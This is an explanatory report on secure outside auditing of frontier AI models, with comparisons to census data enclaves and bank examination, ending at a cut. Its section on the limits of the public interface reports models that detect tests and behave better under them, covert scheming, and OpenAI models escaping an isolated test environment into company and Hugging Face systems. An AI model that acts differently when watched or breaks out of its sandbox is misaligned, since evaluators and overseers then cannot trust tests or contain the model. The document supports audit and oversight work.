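# How outside auditors can inspect frontier AI models without leaking them

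## What auditors need to see and how it can leak

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, usually a large language model, at or near the limit of what current systems can do. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models, and they keep the inner workings of their leading models secret. An audit is an inspection by someone outside the company, who tests the model, checks the company's claims about its safety and may look at how the company makes decisions. Organisations that do this work are also called evaluators or assessors.

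Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits to rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". But depth and security are in tension. A hostile government with a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model without its safeguards. A competitor who learned how the company trained it could build something similar. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Auditors also have secrets to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of held-out test sets, whose questions lose their value if the developer sees them in advance.

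### What an auditor may ask for

A company trains a model by adjusting its weights, first on very large amounts of text and then on examples and graded tasks that shape its behaviour (post-training). Along the way it saves copies, called checkpoints. When the model answers a question, the input passes through its layers as long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and most current models write out a stretch of reasoning before the answer. All of this leaves material to inspect, and so does the company's own paperwork. The list in Brundage and colleagues' appendix runs to more than thirty kinds of access. The main ones are these:

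| Material | Safety question | What a leak would give away |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Does the model have abilities or hidden behaviour that ordinary prompts do not bring out? | The whole model |
| Checkpoints | Did a dangerous tendency appear during training and then drop out of sight? | Earlier versions of the model |
| Activations | Do the model's internal states show signs of deception that its text does not? | Parts of the design, possibly some of the weights |
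| Raw reasoning text | Was a harmful action deliberate or a blunder? Did the model underperform on purpose? | Material for training an imitation |
| Training data and transcripts | Did training reward the behaviour that the company says it avoids? | Data sources and training methods |
| Test transcripts | Do the company's own tests support the results it published? | Hazardous technical content, known weak points |
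| Monitoring logs | Do the safeguards work in real use, including use by staff? | User data, the thresholds that trigger an alarm |
| Incident records | What has already gone wrong, and what did the company do about it? | Security holes still open |
| Code and computing records | Is the audited model the one in service? Are there undeclared training runs? | Methods, layout of the infrastructure |
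| Staff interviews | Do people follow the written procedures? | Plans and unwritten know-how |

Interviews may matter most. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. He says, "These auditors need access to people, primarily."

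### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can only send prompts to a model and read its responses. The model need not be the public version. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as black-box access when a company lets auditors query checkpoints, switch off the safety filters, or use a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

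Grey-box access adds some internal signals. The auditor may see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, look at selected activations, or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on data the auditor chooses. Probabilities save a lot of work. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester will need about 10,000 attempts to see it, while a tester with the probabilities can calculate that answer's rate directly.

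White-box access lets the auditor examine everything, including all activations, the safety filters themselves, and gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output. The company can provide this access without handing over the weights by keeping them on its own servers and having the auditor work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to code, training data, documentation and the findings of internal tests "outside-the-box" access. Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model with access to information in three levels: AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They also treat time as a variable. Auditors often have little of it. For example,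 two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), produced with support from Google, adopts these levels. It divides access into seven types: querying the model, reading its internals, changing its internals, and access to its configuration, its training and evaluation data, the tools and software around it, and the computing infrastructure. The borders between levels are still not fixed. Charnock and colleagues count raw reasoning text as black-box access, but Hurel and colleagues place it at AL2. Readers therefore learn little from the term "grey-box" in an audit report unless the report also lists what the auditor had access to.

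### What the public interface cannot show

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box testing as the minimum every audit needs, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system and accurately reflects how that system would behave in practice.

That last claim has become hard to sustain. Recent models can often distinguish a test from real use, and behave better in the test. Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for AI deception, describes in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages from the model's reasoning in which it speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Nobody can make these edits through a public interface. Reading the reasoning is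 not enough either, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model put the suspicion into words in 0.8%.

A finished model may also carry few traces of what happened in training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) deals with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and nobody can follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may fail one of these conditions even if the final model meets both. Auditors can then use the training data to settle whether the company was rewarding the bad behaviour, and records of decisions to check whether staff repeatedly responded to alarming reasoning by adding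 training examples with nicer reasoning. Each such repair is sensible, but a long series of them comes close to training the model to hide what it is doing. Apollo plans to offer these reviews, and says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training.

The evidence is firmer for internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, much of the activity came from a highly capable internal research model, running with certain safeguards off so that the test would measure its full abilities. An auditor with access only to the public product would not have encountered that model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers the best-behaved system and misses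 a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The public learned the details because OpenAI kept records and released them in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside a report by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

### Five ways for secrets to leak

Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each type of access increases each of several security risks, four of which bear most directly on secrecy. One is "capability reconstruction", which means learning enough about the process to build a similar model.

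| Type of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

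The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and consultation with experts, 39 of whom took part in the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and most of their real cases come from settings other than auditing. The map is still a good guide to where a company should worry. It shows that the material most useful for stealing a model differs from the material most useful for imitating one.

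Bulk copying means taking large files, such as weights or a dataset. The nearest precedent is LLaMA, a model that Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. A slower form is distillation, in which someone collects a very large number of a model's answers and trains an imitation on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models. Raw reasoning text is especially useful for distillation, which is why companies guard it.

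Know-how can leak without anyone copying a large file. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that many of the industry's secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that such secrets leak through conversations, conference talks and visible screens. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Auditors pose a particular risk because one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry methods from one to the next.

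Stolen know-how is worth less than stolen weights to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use it, but it may be worth more to a well-equipped rival because it also improves every later model.

Outsiders can also infer secrets from what a company or an auditor releases on purpose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that benchmark results, outputs and response times can partly reveal a model's architecture, though some training tricks can't be detected this way. Probabilities reveal more. A language model scores all *v* entries in its vocabulary by multiplying an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table of *v* × *h* weights. Since *v* is much larger than *h*, every list of scores the model can produce lies in a space of only *h* dimensions. Anyone who collects more than *h* such lists can put them in a matrix and compute its rank (the number of independent directions in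 it). The rank equals *h*, the model's internal width, which companies usually keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work of this kind by Nicholas Carlini and others as a reason for caution about grey-box access.

A thief may find the auditor an easier target than the company. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to a chatbot supplier, Salesloft, and used them to take large volumes of data from its customers. The customers' defences did not help, because the tokens were genuine. Outsiders can also leak material through carelessness, as when a contractor of Anthropic's left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone on the internet. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and a check of the auditor's security before access begins.

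Their list omits legal compulsion. A court or public authority may order an auditor to hand over documents or testify, and a private confidentiality agreement generally does not excuse the auditor from obeying. The usual security measures against hackers and disloyal employees don't prevent this kind of disclosure. An auditor who never takes copies away has less to hand over, but can still be ordered to testify from memory.

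### Why a size limit protects weights but not know-how

Companies can check and restrict everything that leaves a protected environment, a practice known as egress review. The simplest rule is a limit on how much data can leave.

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 8 bits, or one byte, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. If an auditor may take out reports of at most 10 megabytes, or 10⁷ bytes, smuggling out the weights would take 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 reports, or about 274 years at one a day. Compressing each weight to 4 bits would only halve the number of reports.

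A 2-kilobyte table of the settings that the company used to train the model would take up one five-thousandth of a single report. A size limit low enough to exclude it would leave room for only about 300 words of plain text, too few for a useful audit report, and the auditor could still memorise the important lines. Even complicated know-how would fit in a report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training systems that take tens of thousands of lines of code, and 30,000 lines at 40 bytes each come to 1.2 megabytes.

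Apollo Research makes the same distinction between "diffuse" secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, and "concentrated" ones, which fit into a few sentences. Keeping the analysis on the company's machines and slowing the outflow of data help protect diffuse secrets. The standard protection for concentrated secrets is a non-disclosure agreement, which deters people from leaking but can't stop them. A company also can't always withhold concentrated secrets from the auditor. Apollo points out that to make sense of transcripts from reinforcement learning (training by reward), an auditor has to know the objective and settings such as the batch size, which the 2-kilobyte table would contain.

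The limit has to apply to the total data that leaves during the whole audit, across all of the auditor's accounts. A limit set to protect model weights may be too high to protect transcripts, since 10 megabytes of plain text is around 1.7 million words.

### Two failures to avoid

If the size of an auditor's output doesn't show whether it contains a trade secret or only a finding, someone has to read the output and decide whether it can leave. Companies fear that a lax reviewer will let a secret out, which harms the company, or the public if the model is dangerous.

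The other failure is that the evidence stays hidden and the public must take the verdict on trust, which can happen even when nothing leaks. Charnock and colleagues describe a mild case in which OpenAI formally assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Readers of METR's report have only OpenAI's word for this. A right to redact parts of an auditor's report raises the same problem. "Redactions are going to be a political and commercial question", Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko. Edwards also expects auditors who sit among a company's staff to absorb its outlook, which would make even an unredacted verdict less reliable.

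Measures that prevent leaks can make an audit less reliable. Apollo Research suggests that an auditor could write instructions for scanning training data, have the company run them, and receive only the scores. This would leak little know-how, but the auditor would have to rely on the company to scan the right data and report the scores honestly. Apollo also thinks that nobody could write good instructions without seeing some of the raw data.

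## How statistical data enclaves work

Government statistical offices have for decades let outsiders study confidential data through data enclaves. The offices hold tax records, wage histories and survey answers that economists want to analyse record by record, but the law forbids the offices to reveal what any person or business told them. A data enclave is a controlled room or remote desktop where approved researchers work on these records, called microdata, and take away only results that an official has checked.

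In the United States, the Census Bureau manages the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, most of them on university campuses or inside Federal Reserve Banks. America's DataHub (2023) counted 33. The closest British equivalent is the Secure Research Service of the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

### From proposal to oath

An economist at an American university might want to know whether factories invest less after a merger. Published tables give only totals by industry, so the economist would need the records of individual factories.

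The economist first drafts a proposal with help from an administrator at the nearest data center. The proposal has to show that public data can't answer the question. It also has to offer the Census Bureau some benefit, because the law admits outsiders only as temporary staff who help with the Bureau's own work. The Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) list thirteen kinds of benefit. Most projects need to offer one, but projects that use business records usually need to offer two and pass a review by the Internal Revenue Service, because those records usually contain federal tax information. The economist could offer to compare outside records of mergers with the Bureau's business register, as earlier projects have done, to see whether the register caught the changes of ownership.

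The research must have a statistical purpose, meaning that it describes groups. Nobody may use the records for commercial or regulatory purposes, or to make a decision about a particular person or firm. In the proposal, the economist must also specify which results they will want to take out, from what samples and in how much geographic detail. Reviewers can then identify results that might reveal confidential information before anyone has seen the data. For example, a table of investment by industry and county is likely to have cells with only one or two factories.

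At least two subject experts read the proposal, and other staff check its legality, its disclosure risks and whether the data exist. According to the Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* page, last revised in June 2026, this review takes at most twelve weeks. Reviews by other agencies can add time.

The economist can submit the paperwork for a background check only after that. The check covers fingerprints, past addresses, foreign travel, jobs and references, and ends with an interview by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. Applicants of any nationality must have lived in the US for three of the past five years. The Bureau advises them to allow at least three to four months, so even a smooth application takes about six or seven months from submission to the first day of work.

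The economist then swears an oath and receives Special Sworn Status, which carries the same lifelong duty of secrecy and the same criminal liability as a job at the Bureau. The status covers only the approved project, and nobody is entitled to it. The Bureau can also grant it to people whom federal law requires to audit or inspect the Bureau's own activities.

### Inside the lab

The economist uses a thin client, a terminal without a hard drive, to work on servers that the Bureau runs elsewhere, so the lab holds none of the confidential files. The lab's network has no connection to email or the internet, and researchers may not bring in laptops or USB sticks. Bureau staff must load any outside data or code the economist wants to add. The Bureau keeps names, addresses and Social Security numbers out of the data centers and uses coded identifiers to link records about the same person.

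The Census Bureau's *Researcher Handbook* (2026) sets out the smaller rules. Researchers may not let anyone else into the lab, even a colleague who has forgotten a badge. Printers stamp a warning on every page. Handwritten notes must stay in the lab. To take notes out, researchers must type them up and submit them for review.

These measures protect well against bulk copying. They can't stop the economist from remembering one firm's sales figure, or from photographing it with a mobile phone, which the handbook lets researchers keep in the lab to play downloaded music. The Bureau's application page, however, lists phone use as forbidden. For anything small enough to remember, the Bureau relies on rules about what researchers say or write. They may not discuss unreleased results outside the lab, even with other sworn members of the same project, and they may not write a figure from memory in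 an email to a Bureau employee. Even revealing that a firm appears in the data counts as disclosure.

Some projects can use a remote desktop instead of the lab. New researchers have to start in the lab, and projects with tax data can't use remote access, so the economist will have to work in the lab.

### What reviewers check before a result leaves

After some months, the economist has a regression table ready for a paper and wants to get it out. The economist puts it in a folder with a memo describing each sample and supporting statistics, such as how many firms each number is based on. The center's administrator reviews the request, followed by a disclosure avoidance officer. Riskier requests also go to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. If everyone is satisfied, the Bureau emails the results to the economist. Researchers should allow six weeks.

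The reviewers prefer the output of statistical models to tables of totals, because a regression coefficient estimated from thousands of firms reveals little about any one of them. Researchers who need to report only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant can use a faster review process.

A minimum sample size is the simplest rule. Suppose that every total must cover at least ten firms. The economist submits a table showing that 12 firms invested 480 (in millions of dollars, say). A month later the economist drops one firm, a shipbuilder, from the sample and submits the new total, 430 for 11 firms. Both tables pass the rule. But anyone who has both can subtract one from the other:

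480 − 430 = 50

Subtracting one release from the other shows that the shipbuilder invested 50. Statisticians call this differencing. Together, the two releases create a third sample containing only that firm. The Census Bureau calls a group formed this way an implicit sample and requires researchers to supply supporting statistics for it too. It also urges them to settle on their samples before their first request, and strongly discourages them from taking out intermediate results they won't publish.

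Even a large enough sample can also reveal a firm's approximate figure if that firm dominates the total. If the three firms in an industry invest 100, 30 and 5, the published total is 135. The second firm can subtract its own 30 and learn that the largest firm invested at most 105, which is only 5 percent too high.

The p-percent rule deals with this case. A total fails if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within *p* percent. Write *T* for the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the two largest figures. The second firm's estimate is *T* − *x*₂, which is too high by *T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂, the combined amount of all the smaller firms. The total therefore fails if

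*T* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p*/100) × *x*₁

With *p* set at 10, the left side is 5 and the right side is 10, so the total can't be released. The rule is based on the second firm's estimate because that firm can make the best guess. The third firm would subtract its own 5 from the total and get 130, which is 30 percent too high. The calculation assumes that rivals don't share their figures. If the second and third firms did, they could work out the largest figure exactly.

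Another common test, the (*n*,*k*) rule, blocks a total if its *n* largest contributors make up more than *k* percent of it. Here the top two firms account for 130 of 135, or 96 percent, so the total would fail with *n* = 2 and *k* = 90.

The Bureau keeps some of the numbers in its rules secret, which can matter because knowing them can help a firm estimate a competitor's figure more closely. If the smallest firm's figure were 15 instead of 5, the total would be 145, which passes with *p* = 10, and the second firm could work out only that the largest invested at most 115. If the second firm also knew that *p* was 10, it could infer from the total's publication that the small firms add up to at least a tenth of the largest. Then 1.1 × *x*₁ is at most 115, so *x*₁ is at most 104.5. Knowing *p* therefore cuts the second firm's error from 15 percent to less than 5.

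None of these tests addresses the number of results, and thousands of individually harmless results from one sample may together reveal something that no single one does. The Census Bureau requires extra review if a project releases more than 5,000 estimates from a sample, or more than one for every 30 people or firms in it. The second limit is stricter for samples smaller than 150,000. The Bureau keeps a running count, so the economist can't avoid the extra review by splitting a large request into small ones.

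### The British route and the Five Safes

A British economist would follow a similar process. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, every member of a research team needs accreditation, which the ONS grants only to people who have taken the Safe Researcher Training course, as the UK Data Service's *Apply to access ONS data* explains. A Research Accreditation Panel decides on requests made under the Act. The research has to serve the public good, whereas the American proposal has to benefit the Census Bureau. British accreditation also isn't tied to one project, and it can be used for other secure research services accredited under the Act.

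Researchers can access the data only from approved settings. The ONS monitors the service continuously and forbids access from outside the UK. ADR UK, a research partnership that funds part of the service, reports in *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* that ONS staff check every output, including descriptive text and whole papers.

The ONS organises all this under five headings, the Five Safes. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, trace the idea to 2003 and describe it as the default framework for governing confidential data in many countries and sectors. The American data centers fit it just as well:

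| Heading | What it asks | US data centers | ONS Secure Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Statistical purpose and a benefit to the Census Bureau | Ethical research with a clear public benefit |
| Safe people | Who will use the data, and can they be trusted? | Background check and lifelong oath | Training and accreditation |
| Safe settings | How do they reach the data? | Isolated lab, or remote desktop for some projects | Approved settings within the UK |
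| Safe data | Can the detail be reduced without ruining the research? | No names, addresses or Social Security numbers | De-identified records |
| Safe outputs | Could the results expose someone? | Review by Bureau staff | Review by ONS staff |

The headings are useful because an agency can relax one control if it tightens others. If anyone can download a file, the data in it must be safe without other controls, since the agency can't control who uses the file or how. An enclave can offer far more detailed data because the agency screens the users, secures the room and checks the results.

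That trade has limits, because someone has to decide how much a background check is worth compared with a coarser dataset, and the framework gives no formula for it. The ONS's claim that the five together give data owners "complete assurance" is too strong. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, also ask whether the purpose of a project belongs alongside the other four or ahead of them. There is a good case for putting it first, because strong security doesn't justify a project that shouldn't be done at all.

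### Criminal penalties and lesser sanctions

In the US, researchers who reveal confidential census data face up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The offence is in Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the Census Bureau. (Title 13 still gives the fine as $5,000, but other legislation has raised it.) The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) sets the same maximum penalty for wilfully disclosing data that any federal agency has collected for statistical purposes under a pledge of confidentiality. In the UK, the Digital Economy Act makes it a crime for researchers to pass on personal information they received under its research provisions, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both.

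Title 13 also gives some protection against the courts, which a private confidentiality agreement can't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*, nobody can use a census report as evidence in a lawsuit without the consent of the person or business that supplied it.

A careless academic is unlikely to go to prison, so the Census Bureau also has milder sanctions that escalate with each offence. They apply to unapproved releases even if the information was harmless and reviewers would have approved it. After a first offence, the researcher temporarily loses access and the Bureau usually writes to their head of department. A second brings a one-year ban on new projects and a letter to someone as senior as the university president, and a third brings a lifetime ban. If the release broke the law, the Bureau suspends the researcher's status immediately and may refer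 the case to prosecutors. Two breaches within twelve months can close the data center, which gives the host university a reason to monitor its researchers.

It is hard to say how often any of this happens. The handbook describes the procedure in detail, including a one-hour deadline for reporting a suspected leak of personal information, but lists no cases. A lack of published breaches is weak evidence of safety, because the Bureau would probably never find out if, for example, a researcher told a friend about a firm's sales.

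### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The differencing example used two tables, but the Census Bureau publishes billions of numbers, and each one narrows down what the underlying records can be. Suppose the tables for one small area show three residents, two women and one man, with an average age of 40 for all three and 41 for the women. The three ages must add up to 120 and the women's to 82, so the man is 38, although no table gives his age. With enough tables, a computer can search for every list of residents that fits all the numbers, and sometimes it finds only one.

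John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, and colleagues tried this on the 2010 census. They used published tables to build a record for each of the country's 308.7 million residents, giving the person's block (the smallest census area), sex, age, race and ethnicity. They compared these records with the confidential originals. To see whether an outsider could identify people, they also matched the records they had built to commercial databases containing names and addresses, then checked the resulting names against the originals.

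The Bureau announced in 2019 that 46 percent of the rebuilt records matched an original exactly, and 71 percent matched when ages could be off by a year. The team attached the correct name to records for 17 percent of the population, about 52 million people.

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the experiment had no control group. A block may have a hundred residents, so a made-up person of random age and sex will often match somebody there. In their simulation this happened a little over half the time. Requiring race to match too makes little difference in a block where nearly everyone is the same race. They concluded that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches, and that the experiment didn't demonstrate a credible threat.

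Abowd and a larger team replied to this kind of criticism in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They showed that, with ages grouped into 38 bands, only one set of records fitted 34 published tables in 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. In those blocks, the attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy for 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours. Guessing the most common answer would fail for these people.

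This answers the objection about chance for those 3.4 million people. It doesn't show that the earlier, larger numbers measured real harm, and Ruggles and Van Riper were right that a match rate means little without a baseline. An attacker would also need a good outside list of names, ages and addresses, and would learn only a person's race and ethnicity, which may be easy to find in other ways. How much accuracy the public should give up to prevent that is a policy question. But the Bureau was right on the technical point. It had treated the block tables as safe because they were totals, but many of them contained the individual records in another form.

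### Differential privacy and the 2026 ban on noise

The Bureau responded by adding random noise to its 2020 census figures, using a method called differential privacy. Computer scientists had defined it in 2006. The idea is that a published result should look almost the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. More exactly, let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the procedure that turns data into published results. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

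Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A small ε (epsilon) means strong privacy. For a simple count, an agency can meet the definition by adding random noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve, with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the noise typically shifts the count by two or three. Since *e*^0.5 is about 1.65, no published result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a given person in the data as without them.

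Unlike the older rules, the definition keeps working as results accumulate, because the ε of separate releases add up. Ten such counts about the same people have a total ε of 5, which raises the limit on the ratio to *e*⁵, about 148. An agency can therefore set a total in advance, called a "privacy budget", and divide it among its tables. It doesn't need to guess what an attacker already knows or which tables the attacker will combine.

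The noise is poorly suited to the economist's table of 12 firms, because hiding a firm that might have invested up to 100 takes noise a hundred times larger than hiding a person in a count. With ε at 0.5, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 283, compared with a total of 480. The method works best for large groups in which no member contributes much to the total.

The guarantee also depends on the privacy budget, ε. For the 2020 redistricting tables, the Bureau used a slightly looser version of the definition and set ε for the data on people at about 17. Taken literally, that allows a ratio of around 24 million to one, which is almost no protection in the worst case. Defenders reply that the worst case assumes an attacker who knows every record but one, and that each table used only a small part of the budget. Even with a budget this large, many people who relied on the data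 thought the figures for small places had become less accurate.

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, ended the practice. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans noise in everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The agencies must use coarsening, such as rounding or wider age groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), officials have since argued that noise erodes trust because the advanced techniques are hard to explain.

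Coarsening can stop differencing. If the economist had to round to the nearest 50, the two totals would be 500 and 450, and the shipbuilder's investment could be anything from 0 to 100. But the same rounding would remove most of the information about an industry that invested 40 in total. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), by APDU, an association of people who use public data, argues that the order doesn't guarantee accuracy, since rounding often distorts figures more than modern noise methods do. The association gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants and may lose much of their data. It also reports an indefinite delay to the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the country's main source of yearly local statistics.

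The order has little effect on the data centers. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that outside researchers who write reports there may still use other methods, with a disclaimer that the views are their own. This matters for studies of small areas, because the handbook often requires adding noise to their results.

### Cost and capacity in 2026

The economist's bill depends on where the lab is and whose data the project uses. Universities and other hosts set their own access fees. The BEA, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, charges projects that use its data $7,644 in the first year and $1,992 in each later year at 2026 rates, or $11,628 for three years. Linking an outside file about individuals to the Bureau's records costs at least $25,000 per dataset, as of 2024. Projects typically run for three to five years, so most academics can tolerate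 a wait of six or seven months at the start, but the process would be useless to anyone who needed an answer within a month.

The ONS counted 868 current projects in the British service in July 2026, 254 of which had started in the previous twelve months. A year earlier, ADR UK (2025) reported more than 6,000 accredited researchers, about 1,900 of them active, and 142 datasets.

The American data centers depend on agencies that have been shrinking. The Census Bureau lost an estimated 15 percent of its staff after the 2024 fiscal year, according to a 2025 report by the American Statistical Association. The association's mid-2026 update found that eight statistical agencies had lost at least 18 percent of their purchasing power since 2009, and that the administration wanted further cuts at most of them.

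The ban on noise may increase the data centers' workload just as this happens. Local officials who can no longer find a figure in the public tables can apply to see the underlying records, but they will have to pass the same checks as the economist. APDU expects bottlenecks and warns that many rural communities have no data center nearby and nobody to send to one.

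## How bank examiners keep what they see confidential

Researchers in a data enclave may not use its records to judge a particular firm, but judging a particular bank is a bank examiner's job. Examiners study one bank at a time, can see almost anything in it, and can make it change how it operates. Depositors, investors and rivals would like to read what the examiners find, but the law keeps most of it secret, even after the bank has read it.

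Three federal agencies do most of the bank examination in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises companies that own banks and state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. It delegates much of the daily work to its twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks.

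### What examiners can see

Since 1864, federal law has let examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Other statutes give the Federal Reserve and the FDIC similar powers. A bank can't refuse an examination or bargain over its scope.

Examiners normally carry out a full on-site examination every 12 months, or every 18 months at smaller banks in good condition. Nearly 200 more banks may move to the longer cycle under a rule the agencies issued in September 2026, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

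The agencies assign a team to supervise each of the largest banks year-round, often from desks in the bank's offices. These resident examiners read internal risk reports, meet managers regularly and learn whom to ask about a problem. They can grow too close to the people they supervise, so the agencies rotate the lead examiners, generally after no more than five years.

Examiners record problems as "matters requiring attention", which the bank has to fix. They also score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system known by its initials, CAMELS. A poor score can raise a bank's insurance premiums and block its plans to expand, but the bank may not tell the public its score. In 2005 the agencies reminded banks that this ban applied even when insurers asked for the score before selling liability cover for directors.

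### Why a bank can't publish its own report

The secrecy rules cover confidential supervisory information, or CSI. The Federal Reserve's definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020), includes examination reports, ratings, letters between examiners and the bank, and anything derived from them. All of it "remains the property of the Board", meaning the Federal Reserve's governing board. A bank may not quote a favorable report in its advertising.

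Suppose an examiner asks a bank for a file on a large loan, then writes a letter criticising the loan. The examiner's copy of the file is confidential supervisory information (CSI), but the bank's own copy isn't, because the bank made it for its own business. The letter is CSI no matter who holds it, and so is any part of the minutes that records the bank's directors discussing it.

The bank may show the letter to its lawyers and auditors, and to its own and its affiliates' staff who need it for their work. It may also show the letter to consultants and other contractors who need it for their services and have agreed in writing to protect it, but it must keep a record of what it gave them. The bank needed permission to share the letter with contractors until the Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) dropped that requirement. Almost anyone else must apply to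 the Board's general counsel and show a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality.

The OCC's and the FDIC's own confidentiality rules generally require a bank to get the agency's approval before it discloses information they cover. Both agencies proposed relaxing these rules in 2026.

### Subpoenas, privilege and public records

Journalists and rivals might try to get an examination report through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. Exemption 8 of the act, which courts have read broadly, lets agencies withhold anything contained in or related to reports on the examination, operation or condition of a financial institution.

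Lawsuits are a more serious threat, since shareholders suing a bank want to know what its examiners thought. The judge-made bank examination privilege lets an agency resist handing over its opinions and recommendations. It doesn't protect facts, and a federal appeals court in Washington explained in 1992 that judges may override it for good cause, such as when the evidence is very important and not available elsewhere. The privilege belongs to the agency, so the bank can't waive it.

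The Code of Federal Regulations also covers subpoenas for the Federal Reserve's CSI. Anyone who receives one must inform the Board's general counsel, appear at the appointed time and "respectfully decline" to answer. They may comply only if the Board agrees, or if a federal court orders it after the Board has had a chance to object. The second exception reflects a limit on the Board's power. In a 1995 case involving Bankers Trust, another federal appeals court held that Congress hadn't authorised the Federal Reserve to make anyone disobey a court. Even so, someone with CSI has a government agency to argue for keeping it secret, unlike a party to a private confidentiality agreement.

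A different rule protects the bank's legally privileged material. A company that shows a lawyer's memo to an outsider usually loses the privilege attached to it, and anyone suing the company can then demand the memo. Congress made an exception for banks in 2006, so a bank can now give privileged material to a supervisor and keep its privilege against everyone else. Banks and agencies still disagree about whether examiners can insist on seeing such material.

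### Penalties and next jobs

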